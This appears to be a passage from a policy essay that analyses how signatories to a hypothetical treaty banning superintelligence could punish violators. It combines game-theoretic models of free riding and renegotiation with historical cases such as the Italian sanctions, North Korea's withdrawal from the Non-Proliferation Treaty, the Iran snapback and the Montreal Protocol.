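Their historical argument is more troubling for joint punishment. The powers that imposed the Versailles Treaty after the First World War knew that Germany was breaking the limits on its armed forces, but lacked the will to enforce them. In a longer paper from August, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. It may then keep to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. Supporters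 of precommitment can reply that this reluctance is why signatories should bind themselves before a violation. But a government that expects not to punish violations may also refuse to sign a treaty that would require it to.

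## Would the other signatories carry out the punishment?

Governments that had limited their own AI programs would presumably fear what the forbidden systems could do. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, infers that they would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others too. But Barnett concedes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that leaders might still be unwilling to commit to military action.

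It is reasonable to infer that a government that fears superintelligence will punish a violator when it can stop a dangerous project only by acting itself. The inference is weaker when several states could act, because each would still rather leave the burden to another. It is also weaker once the project has stopped and the violator wants to repair relations. A government that fears superintelligence may also be just as afraid of a violator it depends on.

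### Leaving the work to others

Suppose ten signatories have to respond to an eleventh state that has cheated. If at least six of them impose sanctions, the violator gives in and each of the ten gains 1, whether or not it imposed sanctions. Each signatory that imposes sanctions loses 0.3. A signatory's payoff depends on how many of the other nine impose sanctions.

| | Four or fewer others punish | Exactly five others punish | Six or more others punish |
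|---|---|---|---|
| **It punishes** | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **It stays out** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A signatory gains by punishing only if exactly five others do, because its own decision then determines whether enough states punish. If nobody else punishes, a signatory that does loses 0.3. It is therefore an equilibrium for nobody to punish, meaning that no state can do better by changing its choice alone. It is also an equilibrium for exactly six to punish. If one of the six quit, it would get 0 instead of 0.7, and if one of the other four joined, it would get 0.7 instead of 1. Seven punishers would not be an equilibrium, since any of them could quit and get 1 instead of 0.7.

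Six of the ten signatories must punish, and each would rather be one of the four that don't. There are 210 ways to choose the six. Suppose the signatories can't settle the choice in advance, and each assumes that every other signatory will punish with the same probability, independently of the rest. A signatory's decision changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine punish, and the chance of that is at most about 26 percent. The expected gain from punishing is therefore at most about 0.26, which is less than the loss a signatory takes by punishing, so none of them do it. An agreement could remove this uncertainty by naming the punishers beforehand.

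It could also charge states that stay out. When the other nine are all punishing, a signatory saves 0.3 by staying out, so a charge above 0.3 makes it an equilibrium for all ten to punish. The sanctions would then survive even if four states failed to take part. But if the states that punish the violator also collect the charge, there is no charge when nobody punishes, so it is still an equilibrium for nobody to punish.

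### Punishing those who fail to punish

Charging a state that doesn't help punish a violator is also costly, so signatories may be tempted to leave that to others. This seems to call for a second charge on states that don't collect the first, and so on without end. Abreu (1988) showed in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that a short list of rules is enough if the players keep interacting. They need one plan for normal times and one punishment plan for each player, so eleven states need twelve plans. A player's punishment begins after it breaks the original agreement or fails to help punish another player. If it resists its own punishment, the punishment starts again.

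In the example, a signatory that refused to join the sanctions would become the next target. Suppose this would lower its payoff by 1 in the following round. By refusing, it gains 0.3 now and loses δ later, where δ is its discount factor, so it does at least as well by joining if δ is at least 0.3. The states that are supposed to punish it face the same choice, because any that refused would be the target after that.

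Under Abreu's rules, the punishment has to depend only on who the offender was, not on what it did. A treaty could in principle use the same penalty for training a forbidden system and for failing to join an embargo. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, by Mailath, Nocke and White, gives two examples where this doesn't work, both from games in which each round consists of a sequence of moves. In such games, the punishment may also have to depend on the offense. Governments usually watch what others do before they act, so a real treaty would probably need more than one grade of penalty.

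Abreu's result shows that universal punishment can be an equilibrium, but not that governments will expect it. If each believes that the others will overlook shirking, each does best to overlook it too. Signatories also have to notice the shirking, which is hard when a government votes for an embargo and then lets its companies evade it. A government that expects the violator to build superintelligence within months may not care whether it is sanctioned for shirking next year.

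With only two states, the reasoning becomes rather strange. According to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the usual proof relies on the offender to punish the victim if the victim fails to punish the offender. The United States would have to punish a Chinese violation because it expected China to punish it for failing to do so.

### The temptation to forgive

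The cheated state would more likely return to the agreement with the violator than carry out the punishment. Suppose that the violator's project has been stopped and it offers to return to the agreement. Both states get 2.5 in every round if the cheated state accepts, but only 1.0 if it insists on the permanent race that a grim trigger requires. Dropping an agreed punishment because everyone would now gain from doing so is called renegotiation. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), a working paper from the Norwegian climate research center CICERO, explains that a violator could escape punishment just by inviting the others to renegotiate, since they would all in fact gain.

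A government thinking of cheating can foresee this. If it expects to be forgiven after one round, it expects 3.2 once and 2.5 in every later round from cheating, compared with 2.5 in every round from complying. Cheating is then the better choice, however patient the government is.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, work out which punishments would survive such an offer between two patient players. A punishment has to meet two conditions:

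- The offender must get less than it would from cooperation, even if it responds to the punishment in whatever way suits it best.
- The player that punishes must get at least as much as it would from cooperation.

The second condition gives the punisher a reason to turn down the offer. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.)

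A permanent race fails the second condition, because the punisher gets 1.0 instead of 2.5. But there is another punishment that passes. The violator pauses for one round while the state it cheated advances alone, and then both return to compliance. The cheated state gets 3.2 in that round, so it has no wish to forgive. The violator gets 0.6 by pausing. If it refuses to pause, it gets 1.0, which is still less than 2.5, and its punishment starts again. This deters cheating if

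**3.2 + 0.6δ ≤ 2.5 + 2.5δ,**

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.37. A permanent race requires 0.32, so the milder punishment demands only slightly more patience, and a violator that patient would also accept its round of penance instead of putting it off.

For AI, this penance could be disastrous because it authorizes the cheated state to do more of the development the agreement forbids. A round in which that state advances alone might be long enough for a breakout, and in Gan's payoffs it carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

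A safer punishment would have the violator compensate the states it cheated, for instance by forfeiting a deposit to them. Those states would then gain by insisting on the punishment. But if they go on complying while they collect, the violator could cheat again and get another 3.2, which breaks Farrell and Maskin's first condition. Compensation therefore has to either come with closer inspection or remove the means of cheating. Handing over AI chips might both compensate the cheated states and remove the means of cheating, since the chips are valuable to the recipients and the violator can no longer train with them.

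Farrell and Maskin also describe models by other economists in which forgiveness is harder to arrange. In one, any player can insist at any time on going back to the original plan. For a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. A treaty could imitate this by requiring every signatory's consent to lift a penalty. The rule would help only if at least one signatory wanted the penalty to continue, which is another reason for compensation. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, however, models the offers and replies themselves and finds that even extremely patient players may be unable to sustain some outcomes that would be possible without renegotiation.

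### How many countries can hold together

The economist Scott Barrett applied this kind of reasoning to treaties among many countries. His paper *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. What counts as small depends on the problem, with limits ranging from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

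A simple game shows how the limit arises. Each country's restraint costs it 1 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of v, which is less than 1. If N countries all restrain themselves, each gets vN − 1. If one cheats, the others abandon restraint until the offender has restrained itself alone for a round, and in that round each of them gets v. They will go through with this only if v is at least as large as vN − 1, that is, if

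**N ≤ 1 + 1/v.**

When v is 0.6, the limit is below three, so three countries are too many. When v is 0.01, up to 101 countries can cooperate, but each would gain at most 0.01 from the treaty, because the same condition caps each country's gain at v.

*Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, part of a study published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, describes the same pattern. A few countries can gain a lot by cooperating, as the four members of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty did, but a large number can keep cooperating only when there is little to gain. The analysis assumes that countries hardly discount the future, so less patient countries would find cooperation even harder.

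The limit depends on how the members punish, so the enormous gains that supporters expect from an AI agreement don't necessarily rule out a broad one. In the game above, every other country joins the punishment, and the punishers hurt one another by abandoning restraint. Suppose instead that ten countries belong, v is 0.3, and only three carry out the punishment.

Full cooperation gives each of the ten countries 2.0. During the punishment, the three countries that punish get 2.1 each, so they don't want to forgive. The offender gets at most 1.8 if it resists, so the punishment leaves it worse off than cooperating. With only three countries punishing, all ten can cooperate, compared with at most four when everyone punished. The six bystanders get only 1.1 each in the punishment round and would prefer to forgive, so the arrangement works only if they can't overrule the three.

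Barrett's limit also comes from a game in which countries can punish only by ceasing to cooperate. Trade restrictions, like those in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, put most of the cost on the target and let everyone else keep honoring the treaty's main commitment. Keeping that commitment matters more for AI than for pollution, because a country that pollutes for a year in response to a violation does limited damage, while one that restarts a race to superintelligence may do irreversible damage.

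Another group of models predicts how many countries would join a treaty. The earlier ones used particular formulas for costs and benefits and usually predicted small coalitions, except perhaps when there was little to gain. Karp and Simon (2012) show that this result isn't general, since a large coalition can be stable even when the potential gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, also get large coalitions, which can grow over time, by assuming that members cooperate only in part. They find a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. A shallow AI agreement might require states only to report large training runs. Many states might sign it, but it would do little to prevent a breakout.

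### Pledges and sanctions in a simulated race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model promises and punishment in an AI race. Two developers at a time compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has gained. The model follows a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies are doing best.

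In most of the runs, developers can move 1.5 times faster by skipping precautions. In that case, haste spreads when the chance of disaster is below about 78 percent, and caution spreads when it is higher. But haste is better for the developers as a group only when the chance is below about 33 percent. Between those two levels, haste spreads even though the group would do better with caution.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both make it. Some developers keep it and punish a partner that cheats, while others keep it but never punish. Some promise and then cheat. The rest refuse to promise, and may be either careful or reckless. The model has two kinds of sanction:

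- **Peer sanctions.** The cheated developer slows the cheat down, but loses some speed itself.
- **Institutional sanctions.** An outside body slows the cheat down, at no cost to the developer it cheated.

When all reckless developers faced sanctions, sanctions that harmed the target a lot and the punisher little also suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the group. Punishing only developers that had broken a pledge avoided this. Pledges also led to more caution in the middle range of risk when sanctions were not very efficient. One reason is that the developers that punish take precautions only with partners that have pledged, so a reckless developer can't exploit them by refusing to pledge.

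Peer and institutional sanctions gave similar results. Some cheats survived peer sanctions when punishing slowed both developers equally, and weaker institutional sanctions brought less improvement in the middle range. Each race has only two developers, so one that has been cheated can't leave the punishing to a third. The developers that punish follow a fixed rule and the outside body always acts, so neither can be persuaded to forgive. These assumptions may explain why the outside body didn't do much better, even though it relieves developers of the burden of punishing.

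The model therefore leaves out much of what makes enforcement among governments difficult. It also assumes that developers that refuse to sign can take risks freely, which is sensible when a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, but would be hard to defend if superintelligence endangered everyone. A more useful lesson for a treaty is to have signatories restrain themselves only toward each other, so that outsiders have less to gain by staying out.

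### When the violator is the strongest member

Suppose that, in the example with ten signatories, the violator can retaliate, which raises the cost of punishing from 0.3 to 1.2. Even a signatory whose decision determines whether enough states punish now gets −0.2 by punishing and 0 by staying out. Punishment by exactly six states is no longer an equilibrium, and a charge on shirkers would have to exceed 1.2 to get all ten to punish.

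Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, model such a case in NATO. The alliance's strongest member, the United States, has pressed Denmark to give up Greenland, and each ally has to decide whether to help resist. In a simplified form of the model, an ally that expects n others to act does better to join them when

**V − K/(n + 1) > W − H(n/N).**

V is what the ally gains by upholding the rule against coercing members and by helping Denmark. K is the total cost of enforcement, which the participants split. W is the benefit of staying quiet, and H is the embarrassment of standing aside, which grows with the share of the N allies that act.

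As more allies join, each bears less of the burden and staying out becomes more embarrassing, so joining becomes worthwhile once enough others do. Suppose there are 30 allies, with V = 0.5, K = 3, W = 0.6 and H = 0.6. An ally will join if it expects at least 15 others to join. If the violator is strong enough to double K, that number rises to 20. If the allies also depend on the violator for protection, so that W rises to 0.9, an ally will stay out even if it expects all 29 others to join.

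These values, like those in the paper, are illustrative, so the model can help explain the difficulty but can't be used to measure it. Adl and Williams test their predictions by having eight AI models play governments, and the results are better evidence of how those AI models behave than of how NATO would.

One interpretation of Denmark's Arctic defense program, worth about $6 billion, is that Denmark is trying to lower the critical number by showing that one ally is already committed. A strong member can have the opposite effect by shrinking the group that decides. For example, the United States has been handling more Arctic defense through NORAD, its joint command with Canada, which leaves out the European allies.

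Before 2025, in their account, the United States helped sustain enforcement because it was powerful and usually followed the alliance's rules. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, because the United States and China would be its most important enforcers and also the states best able to cheat. After an American violation, Japan or Germany would have to punish the country that protects it and supplies much of its AI.

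### Picking off the others one at a time

A superpower wouldn't have to face the whole coalition at once. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their conditions are enough with three or more players, because some of them could make a separate deal. In a 2021 Marathon Initiative paper, the American strategist Elbridge Colby describes a military version, in which Beijing could use force or threats to detach American allies one at a time until the coalition was too weak to resist.

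Washington could treat the middle-power agreement the same way. Leicht calls that proposal an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and sees great rewards for any member that defects. Nagy gives a discouraging recent example in *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure*. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to jointly resist Trump's tariff threats, and Nagy considers this more a structural problem, a prisoner's dilemma with several players, than a failure of diplomacy.

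A reply to Colby in The Spectator Australia disputes his view that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. According to the reply, they differ in size, location and priorities, but have more reason to unite the more the United States coerces them. They do seem to share an interest in resisting, but each can still hope that the others will do it, as the tariff case suggests.

The example with ten signatories shows how much a violator might have to offer. If exactly six are punishing, the violator has to win over only one of them, with an offer worth a little more than 0.7. Suppose instead that all ten are punishing because shirkers face a charge of 0.5. Each of the first four to leave saves 0.3 but pays the 0.5 charge, so an offer of just over 0.2 is enough to persuade it. The fifth departure ends the sanctions, and presumably the charge too, so that state would want 0.7.

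The total is about 1.5. In the running payoffs, a successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than an open race, so a violator could cover it. If the charge for deserting the coalition were 1, the total would rise to 3.5, more than the violator would gain. A heavy charge could therefore hold the coalition together, although it might also discourage states from joining.

These figures overstate the coalition's strength, because a superpower can use threats as well as offers, and it gives up very little when a threat works. Acting together, as the middle-power agreement proposes, might protect a small country from tariffs if its partners made up some of its losses. It wouldn't help much if the United States threatened to withdraw troops from South Korea, since no other member could replace them quickly.

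### Matching the commitment to the problem

No single commitment deals with all of this. The table matches each obstacle with the measures that address it most directly.

| Obstacle | Measures that help most | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatories leave punishment to others** | Naming the punishers in advance, charging shirkers, domestic laws that require sanctions | Someone has to certify the violation and collect the charge |
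| **Signatories forgive the violator** | Compensation for the states it cheated, requiring every signatory's consent to lift a penalty | The violator might cheat again while it pays |
| **Signatories fear a strong violator** | Deposits it can't recover by force, alternative suppliers, chips that stop working without others' approval | It has to accept these weaknesses before it cheats |

A treaty duty to punish makes shirking easier to identify but does little to prevent renegotiation, because the governments that agreed to the duty can also agree to waive it. A domestic law requiring punishment is somewhat harder to waive. Automatic penalties help prevent free riding, but if a majority can switch them off, the violator needs to persuade only that majority.

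A deposit can discourage both free riding and forgiveness if it is paid to the states that punish. In the example, each punishing state needs a reward of more than 0.3 to prefer punishing to forgiving, so the deposit would have to be more than 3 for ten punishers, or more than 1.8 for six named ones. A state that punished alone would collect the whole deposit, so "nobody punishes" would no longer be an equilibrium. However, the states judging a suspected violation would profit from finding one.

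The most promising commitments for punishing a superpower are those that take the least courage to carry out after a violation, such as chip licenses that other countries can decline to renew. But the superpower would have to give other countries that power over its chips in advance.

The main obstacle to punishment depends largely on who belongs to the agreement. If the only members were the United States and China, a cheated state could not leave the punishment to others, and it would be strong enough to carry it out. But the two governments could forgive each other in a single meeting, so their agreement would most need a punishment that the cheated state prefers to reconciliation. A coalition of middle powers would have more trouble keeping its members in line, so it would most need to ensure that members lose heavily by deserting.

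## What past treaties and experiments show about punishment

Since the First World War, governments have often done too little about treaty violations or acted too late. But this record understates how well threats can deter cheating, because when a threat succeeds, there is no violation for historians to study.

Fred Iklé, a RAND strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised the problem of punishing violations when the main arms control debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He returned to the subject in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

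Fred Iklé was pessimistic about whether treaty violations would be punished, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. He expected the public to soon forget a violation. Economic and political sanctions would restrain cautious governments better than adventurous ones, and the cheated state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Iklé thought military measures would also be needed. Restorative measures would return the cheated state to its military position before the treaty, while punitive measures would add a further buildup that could leave the violator worse off in the long run. Restoration alone would tempt a cheater, who could think, "heads you lose, tails we're even".

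In the running example, a return to the race is restorative and the penalty F is punitive. Restoration alone deters fairly well when a government values the agreement at 2.5. If a government values it at only 1.2, deterrence without a penalty requires a detection chance of 2.0 / 2.2, or 91 percent. A penalty of 1 lowers this to 2.0 / 3.2, or 62.5 percent. This drop of about 28 percentage points is nearly three times the drop for a government that values the agreement at 2.5, so penalties matter most for the signatories that value the agreement least.

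Iklé warned that punishing a violation would require a "double sacrifice", since the cheated state would have to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race. With AI, a faster race would defeat the purpose of the agreement, so signatories would need to punish the violator in some other way, such as by cutting off its access to chips or trade.

### Do treaties need penalties?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that penalties have little to do with why states usually keep their treaties. Officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they tend to follow existing rules. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and may discover new interests while negotiating. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove states generally comply. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and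 Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to count that record statistically.

Chayes and Chayes think that when states break a treaty, it is usually because the rules are ambiguous, the government has weak control over private companies, or changing an economy takes time. Governments rarely use sanctions because they are expensive, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. Clearer rules, more openness, better ways to settle disputes, and technical or financial help would do more good.

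The Reagan administration's missile defense program shows how countries could disagree in good faith about whether an AI treaty had been broken. The administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defense without breaking the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each proposed test against a detailed set of rules. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the design limits that made a test acceptable. A government might similarly convince itself that an AI treaty permitted a new training method, while its rivals saw only the result and considered it forbidden.

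In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that compliance looks easy because most treaties require little. In their analogy, a school orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it chooses easier music. States likewise avoid treaties they couldn't enforce, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary.

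In one example, two countries would each charge 100 percent tariffs if they had no treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits, so they require the threat of longer retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

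Arms control offers some support for this view. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and SALT II would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent. Countries violated the more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s many times. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came to nearly 36,000. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

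Trade rules became stricter and easier to enforce at the same time. Under the old world trade agreement, an accused country could block both a ruling against it and any retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless all members agree to stop it. Downs and colleagues think countries would not have accepted the stricter rules without this protection against cheating.

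The nuclear arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s are harder to fit to Downs and colleagues' argument, because they required deep cuts but contained no special penalties. Downs and colleagues respond that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so Moscow might have cut its forces anyway.

An agreement not to build superintelligence would require the leading states to give up far more than most treaties do, so the good record of undemanding treaties is weak evidence of whether those states would comply without penalties. Help and clearer rules could still prevent accidental violations, particularly where a government has trouble controlling its AI companies. Chayes and Chayes also point out that a high chance of discovery can deter a violator even without sanctions, as in the running example.

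### Italy keeps its oil

The members of the League of Nations made one of the strongest promises of joint punishment in history. If a member went to war in breach of the League's Covenant, Article 16 treated this as an act of war against all the others, who were to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. In 1921 the League's Assembly weakened the promise by resolving that each member should decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

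Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on October 3, 1935. The League's Council found Italy in breach within days, and about 50 governments agreed to impose sanctions, which began on November 18. These governments stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned exports to Italy of some raw materials, such as rubber and tin, but not oil. Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

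The reasons resemble those that Iklé later gave. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and feared that Italy would attack them if they cut off its fuel. The United States, which was not a League member, might have replaced some of the lost oil. In December the British and French foreign ministers agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, but abandoned it after the press revealed it. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and League members ended the sanctions in July. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week.

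Members kept their promise only in part. They acted in just over six weeks, but chose penalties that would not force a confrontation. An AI treaty that required "sanctions" without naming them would let signatories make the same choice. Chips are the closest equivalent of Italy's oil, and a treaty could require signatories to stop selling them to a violator. A chip embargo would work best early in a violation, before the violator had built up a stock, because a data center can keep using the chips it has, whereas an army burns its fuel and soon needs more.

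AI signatories might have more at stake than Britain and France had in Ethiopia, but they too could need the violator as an ally.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

In the 1970s the United States threatened to cut off support to countries that sought nuclear weapons, and Congress began writing the threat into law in 1976. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) studies the effect using global data from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs.

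Since the late 1970s, the sanctions have deterred countries from starting weapons programs but have not stopped programs already under way. Nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did afterward, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher. Countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan had already begun programs but gave them up to protect their relations with Washington.

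The sanctions that Washington imposed look ineffective because the countries that ignored the threat of sanctions were mostly those with little to lose. Suppose 20 governments want a forbidden program. The threat of sanctions deters 16 of them, and sanctions stop one of the four that go ahead. The success rate of imposed sanctions would be 25 percent, although the policy had stopped 17 of the 20 programs.

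The threat's effect is also easy to overestimate. If ten of the 16 governments would have given up the idea anyway, the threat deterred only six, but the list of imposed sanctions would look the same. Miller reduces this problem by comparing countries with different levels of dependence, before and after the threat became credible. But in the same years, many more countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suppliers tightened their controls on nuclear exports, which makes the threat's effect harder to isolate. Julia MacDonald, writing in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, still finds the evidence for the role of sanctions convincing.

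For AI, these results suggest that a penalty would do most to deter countries that depend on the signatories and have not yet started a dangerous project. It would probably do much less to stop the United States or China, which already have advanced programs and depend less on others. A treaty might partly address this by setting its limit at a step that neither has taken. A state that has not yet built a giant training cluster has fewer sunk costs and fewer powerful supporters of the project than a state that has nearly finished using one.

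The threat Miller studied also came from one dominant country, the United States, so it depended on consistent US policy rather than on a coalition. Another contribution to the ISSF roundtable cites Trump's exit from the Iran deal as a sign that presidents are tempted to abandon commitments made by the other political party.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In 1992, inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, but suspended the notice one day before it took effect. As the crisis grew, the United States pressed for sanctions and considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts,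 the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in that decision.

The bargain broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on January 10, 2003, announced it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming it had served all but the last day of its notice period in 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, reported the matter to the Security Council in February. The Council did not impose nuclear sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and 45 months after its withdrawal. North Korea has since tested five more weapons.

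Other governments had known about North Korea's program for more than a decade, so detection was not the main problem. China opposed early sanctions because it feared that North Korea would collapse on its border, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul if anyone attacked. Many treaty members also had little reason to get involved. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members showed little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

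Superintelligence would threaten distant countries too, so an AI violation should worry more signatories. A project that needs huge data centers would also be easier to disrupt than North Korea's nuclear program, which began with one small reactor. But a powerful ally could protect an AI violator in the same way, and the signatories might not have 45 months to overcome that ally's objections.

Weak enforcement may also affect how other members behave. Kaplow (2014) proposes that when states comply mainly because others do, an institution's past record influences their decisions. Data on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation rules strongly support this. The first violation of an AI agreement would therefore also affect all the other signatories, who would learn how far they could rely on the promised punishment.

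### The snapback on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a rule meant to keep governments friendly to Iran from blocking punishment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the Security Council suspended UN sanctions. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Russia and China, which might otherwise have used their vetoes to protect Iran, therefore could not stop the sanctions from returning.

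The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60 percent purity, a short step from the 90 percent needed for weapons. By then the threat of UN sanctions was a much weaker deterrent, because American sanctions were already doing great damage. In the running example, F includes only losses that a violator could have avoided by complying.

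The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations in June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined during the 12-day war that followed. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger the snapback of UN sanctions until August. Britain says the snapback took effect on September 28 and restored six sanctions resolutions, according to a United Nations transcript. The Europeans could have used this penalty throughout, but they waited six years after Iran's first breaches.

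Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they refuse to recognize it. They argue that the Europeans had no standing to trigger the snapback and that all the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Council members have been unable to agree on a chair for the committee that is supposed to oversee the sanctions. In September 2026, China and Russia again rejected the committee's legitimacy and effectively blocked its work, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed* (2026).

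That month the IAEA's board also reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, but new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

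The military strikes did much more damage to Iran's nuclear program than the sanctions did, but they also made the program harder to monitor. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. They continued to visit other declared sites until the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and since then have inspected only the Bushehr power plant. They can no longer verify the location or size of Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, which was about 440 kilograms before the first strikes. That could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began.

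Iran says inspections can't resume while it is under threat of attack. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June raised hopes of a settlement, but the 60 days set aside for a final agreement passed without one. In early December a commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Strait of Hormuz remained closed, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The United States is blockading Iranian ports in response to the closure of the strait, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). In a letter of December 2, Iran repeated that the Council resolution behind the snapback had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi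 questioned the value of belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it had not prevented attacks on Iran, according to World Israel News' *Iran sets seven demands to end war with US* (2026).

The running example shows why the loss of inspectors matters. Suppose that they had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation in time, which is enough to deter cheating without any added penalty. If an attack led the violator to expel them and lowered that chance to 20 percent, the others would then need a penalty of at least 1.3 to deter another attempt. (This comes from setting 0.7 / (2.2 + F) equal to 0.2.)

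An AI violator could hide its most valuable results even more easily than Iran could hide uranium. An airstrike can destroy a data center, but not copies of the trained model and research stored elsewhere. The violator would still need chips to use them, so a strike could delay the project considerably. The snapback shows that automatic penalties can get past a veto, but governments still have to enforce them. Signatories could avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a penalty that doesn't require the cooperation of the violator's friends, such as withholding chips that those friends can't supply.

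Iran has far less power than the United States or China, yet it responded to the 2026 attacks by disrupting the world's energy supply. Signatories considering force against a major AI power would have to expect worse retaliation. The legality of striking first is a separate obstacle.

### Trade limits that hardly anyone had to suffer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging case. Its members agreed to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. They also agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members and to restrict trade with them in some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to give up most of their potential trading partners.

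Countries that stayed outside the treaty broke no promise, but the trade limits made staying out more expensive with each new member. South Korea and other exporters of manufactured goods had good reason to join. Every UN member eventually did, so members did not have to keep the limits in place against a large group of holdouts. A record of penalties imposed would therefore list almost none, even if the threat had been essential.

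The treaty gave developing countries a reason to join besides the threat. According to Chayes and Chayes, it was the first to help them substantially with the costs of compliance. Four years after the signing, only about half of the members had fully reported their CFC consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. Other members gave them assistance instead of punishing them. Members had first agreed to halve their CFC use by 2000, but by 1990 they had committed to a complete phaseout.

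Downs and colleagues are more skeptical about what the treaty achieved. Most of the early reductions came before ratification, and studies they cite, including one by Scott Barrett, suggest countries were willing to make much of the original cut anyway. This objection is stronger for the first targets than for the later phaseout.

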